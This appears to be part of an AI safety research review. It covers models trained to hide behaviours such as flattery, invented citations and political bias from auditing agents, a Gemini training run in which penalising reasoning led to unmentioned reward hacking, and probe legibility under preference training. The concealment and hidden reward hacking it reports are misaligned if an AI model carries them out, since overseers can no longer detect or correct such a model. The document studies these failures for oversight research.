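The strongest evidence that training pressure can make behaviour harder to see comes from models trained to conceal a behaviour. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) trained copies of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. It used two methods to train each behaviour. One used 3,000 conversations that demonstrate the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones, and the other used 40,000 synthetic documents about fictional tests in which the model had shown the behaviour.

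Many of these models admitted to the behaviour when asked, so they were poor substitutes for a model that conceals its behaviour. The researchers therefore collected prompts that drew out confessions and rewrote the answers to remove them. They fine-tuned one version of each model on the rewritten answers and trained another with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from answers individually labelled good or bad, using the original confessions as bad examples. Combining fourteen behaviours, two ways of installing them and two kinds of training against confession produced 56 models.

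Both kinds of training made confessions much rarer, and KTO reduced them more. But this extra training was not the only reason models failed to confess. Before it, all the document-trained models confessed often, while most of the demonstration-trained models did not confess reliably. Training on descriptions of its own behaviour may make a model better able to describe that behaviour.

An auditing agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. A run succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses named the behaviour. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3 per cent of runs on the easiest group, the document-trained models with supervised training against confession, and in 22.2 per cent on the hardest group, the demonstration-trained models with KTO. For the hardest group, nine of the 12 extra tools lowered the agent's success rate compared with ordinary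 conversation alone, and the best raised it by only 2.1 percentage points.

KTO hid less than the averages suggest. When the agent used only ordinary conversation, it succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs across all 56 models. The published figures for the separate groups imply about 37 per cent for the models with supervised training against confession and 34 per cent for those with KTO. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in ordinary answers, so an auditor can find them without a confession. KTO mainly made the additional tools less useful. Tools that read or change activations raised the agent's success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest group, but lowered it by three to four percentage points on the KTO models.

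One tool remained effective on the document-trained models after KTO. It has the model continue many pieces of raw text outside the usual chat format, and the agent that used it identified the behaviour in 86.6 per cent of runs after supervised training against confession and 82.6 per cent after KTO. Training had taught these models not to confess in conversation, but traces of their training documents still appeared in other kinds of text they wrote.

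This is evidence that adversarial training can make a model harder to read, but not that more training does. The training against confession changed only a LoRA adapter, and KTO produced more concealment than supervised training despite using half the learning rate. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that explicitly penalising confessions increases concealment. What the training penalised therefore seems to matter more than the amount of training.

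There is also no sign that hiding a behaviour made it more durable. The researchers froze the correction that installed the behaviour while they trained a second one against confession, then added the two together. Anyone who had the second correction could subtract it and recover the model that confessed more readily. Szablewski and colleagues also point out that AuditBench does not match the strength of the behaviours, which weakens the comparison between groups. Some models may have been harder to audit because they showed their behaviour less often.

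### Penalising what a monitor can see

Developers could make the same mistake unintentionally if they penalise a model for what a monitor detects. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run in which a penalty for reward hacking (getting a high score without properly doing the task) was also applied to the model's written reasoning. Dragan and Popa (2026) say in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that this was an accident. The run was not part of a released model.

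Over the run, words associated with hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start of training, and that the 26 per cent rise applies to the shortcuts themselves, so that it took 126 at the end. The number it did not mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while the number it did mention would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Most of the drop in hacking-related words would then come from the model describing its shortcuts more briefly or in other terms. A developer who counted those words would think the problem had shrunk by more than half, although the model was taking more shortcuts.

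In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacking about as often throughout training. This supports the explanation that the pressure led the model to mention hacking less. However, the comparison involves only two small runs and may not apply to other companies' models. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, notes that Gemini models generally have more control over what they write in their reasoning than OpenAI's do. Such models might more easily learn not to mention hacking, though it is unclear which model Google used in the run.

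Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, cite evidence that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards can shift a model's internal states so that probes detect less, even when its behaviour appears to have improved. A monitor is therefore not necessarily safe to train against just because it reads activations instead of text.

When Haselhorst and colleagues trained a backdoored model to evade their detector, the hidden behaviour weakened. Hiding does not always have this effect, since in Google's run the signs of hacking increased as the model mentioned hacking less.

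All this supports the advice to discard a bad run instead of training against the signal. Discarding has limits of its own, however, which depend on how hard alignment is. Suppose a monitor catches 90 per cent of deceptive models and never raises a false alarm, and a developer restarts training until a model passes. If one run in ten produces a deceptive model, the chance that the accepted model is deceptive is

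(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9) ≈ 1 per cent

If nine runs in ten do, the chance is

(0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1) ≈ 47 per cent

In the second case the developer would also need about five runs on average before one passed. Discarding runs works poorly when few of them turn out well, unless the developer finds the fault in the training and makes good runs more common. Restarting the training of a large model is expensive, so a developer whose runs keep failing would be strongly tempted to train against the monitor. In this way, difficult alignment could lead to opaque models even if heavy training did not hide anything by itself.

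### Preference training that made activations easier to read

Sinha and colleagues give a reason to doubt that stronger training reduces legibility with every method, so the trade-off may not be fixed. They trained three small chat models with each of six preference methods, using LoRA corrections of the same rank. The methods were DPO, KTO, GRPO, PPO (the usual algorithm for RLHF), SimPO (a version of DPO without the fixed reference model) and ORPO (which adds a penalty for rejected answers to ordinary supervised training).

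They then trained linear probes to tell preferred answers from rejected ones, using the difference in the model's activations between the two. The table gives the probes' accuracy at the best layer, in per cent.

| Further training | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B | SmolLM3-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.4 | 89.0 | 76.6 |
| KTO | 95.8 | 97.0 | 92.2 |
| GRPO | 94.6 | 94.8 | 81.8 |
| PPO | 84.7 | 89.0 | 76.6 |
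| SimPO | 84.6 | 89.1 | 76.6 |
| DPO | 80.3 | 84.7 | 76.7 |
| ORPO | 78.6 | 85.4 | 76.9 |

KTO made preferences easier to read in all three models, while DPO and ORPO made them harder to read in two. KTO and DPO used the same learning rate and one pass through their data, so the amount of training does not explain this difference between them.

The fall in the probes' accuracy under DPO is probably real, because SimPO used the same version of the preference data and the same learning rate but did not reduce accuracy. The rise under KTO is less certain, because the probes for each method used pairs from that method's version of the data, and the KTO pairs may have been easier to separate. The paper is also inconsistent about where the activations came from. The main text says they came from the end of each answer, but an appendix says they came from the end of the prompt, before the model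 has read either answer.

ORPO's result may reflect damage to the model more than behaviour that is harder to see. Its learning rate was ten times DPO's, and the Llama model's average score on a conversation test fell from 6.33 to 2.12 out of 10. A model that can hardly hold a conversation may no longer distinguish good answers from bad ones at all.

How easy a change is to see also depends on the tool used to look for it. Sinha and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the same models, and the autoencoder captured 93.3 per cent of the variation in the Llama model's activations before KTO and 70.5 per cent after. The two figures come from different layers, which could account for much of the gap. Still, a training method can make one property easier for a probe to find while making the activations as a whole harder to describe.

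KTO made models harder to audit in AuditBench but made preferences more readable in Sinha and colleagues' experiments. These results are compatible because AuditBench used KTO to punish a model for disclosing something, whereas Sinha and colleagues used it to reward generally better answers. A description of KTO, or any other algorithm, as transparent or opaque should therefore say what the training rewarded. The models in the latter experiments also had no hidden behaviour, so their readable preferences don't show that secrets would be readable too.

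### Durability and legibility in the same models

None of the studies described here measures both how hard a behaviour is to change and how easy it is to detect across models trained in different ways. The closest evidence is from two separate pieces of work on the Sleeper Agents models, whose backdoors survived standard safety training but were easy to detect with simple probes. So a behaviour that is hard to remove can still be easy to detect, at least when its trigger is in the prompt.

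Comparisons between studies give mixed evidence for a trade-off between how durable a behaviour is and how easy it is to see. In de la Fuente and Conmy's test, the improved behaviour lasted better in a model that had first trained on documents than in one trained on demonstrations alone. In AuditBench, document-trained models were also easier to audit. If both results hold generally, training on documents makes behaviour both more durable and easier to see, which is the opposite of what the trade-off predicts. Latent adversarial training also fits the trade-off badly, since it made unlearning more durable in one study and gave refusal a cleaner internal representation in another.

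Behaviour from a developer's main training is the most likely to be both durable and hard to see. The good behaviour that Tice and colleagues instilled during pretraining survived billions of tokens of post-training, and ordinary chat training leaves little trace that Minder and colleagues' method can detect. The integrated habits in Szablewski and colleagues' models were also among the hardest to identify. These behaviours are probably hard to see because the relevant examples are spread thinly through varied data, which can happen without any adversarial pressure.

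All of these comparisons combine different models, behaviours and tools, so they can't establish whether behaviour that is harder to change is harder or easier to see. A direct test looks feasible because Szablewski and colleagues have released their models. Researchers could give every version of a habit the same untargeted training, record how much of the habit survives, and compare that with how easily each tool had identified it beforehand. They would need to match the habits for strength, because a strong habit is likely to be both easier to see and slower to disappear. Otherwise, durable habits could seem easier to see even if they are harder to see at equal strength.
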